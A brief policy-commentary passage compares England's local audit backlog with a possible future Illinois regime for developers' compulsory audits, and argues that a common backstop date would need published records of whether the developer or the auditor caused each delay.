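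In England's local audit backlog, hundreds of public bodies depended on a handful of audit firms, so the regulator could fairly ask readers not to blame councils for disclaimers beyond their control. A developer that has missed three of its own reports has usually caused the backlog itself and has a weaker claim to a fresh start. That could change in Illinois after 2028 if a shortage of auditors prevents several developers from getting their compulsory audits finished. A common backstop date might then be justified, provided the state also published, as England does, whether the developer or the auditor was late.
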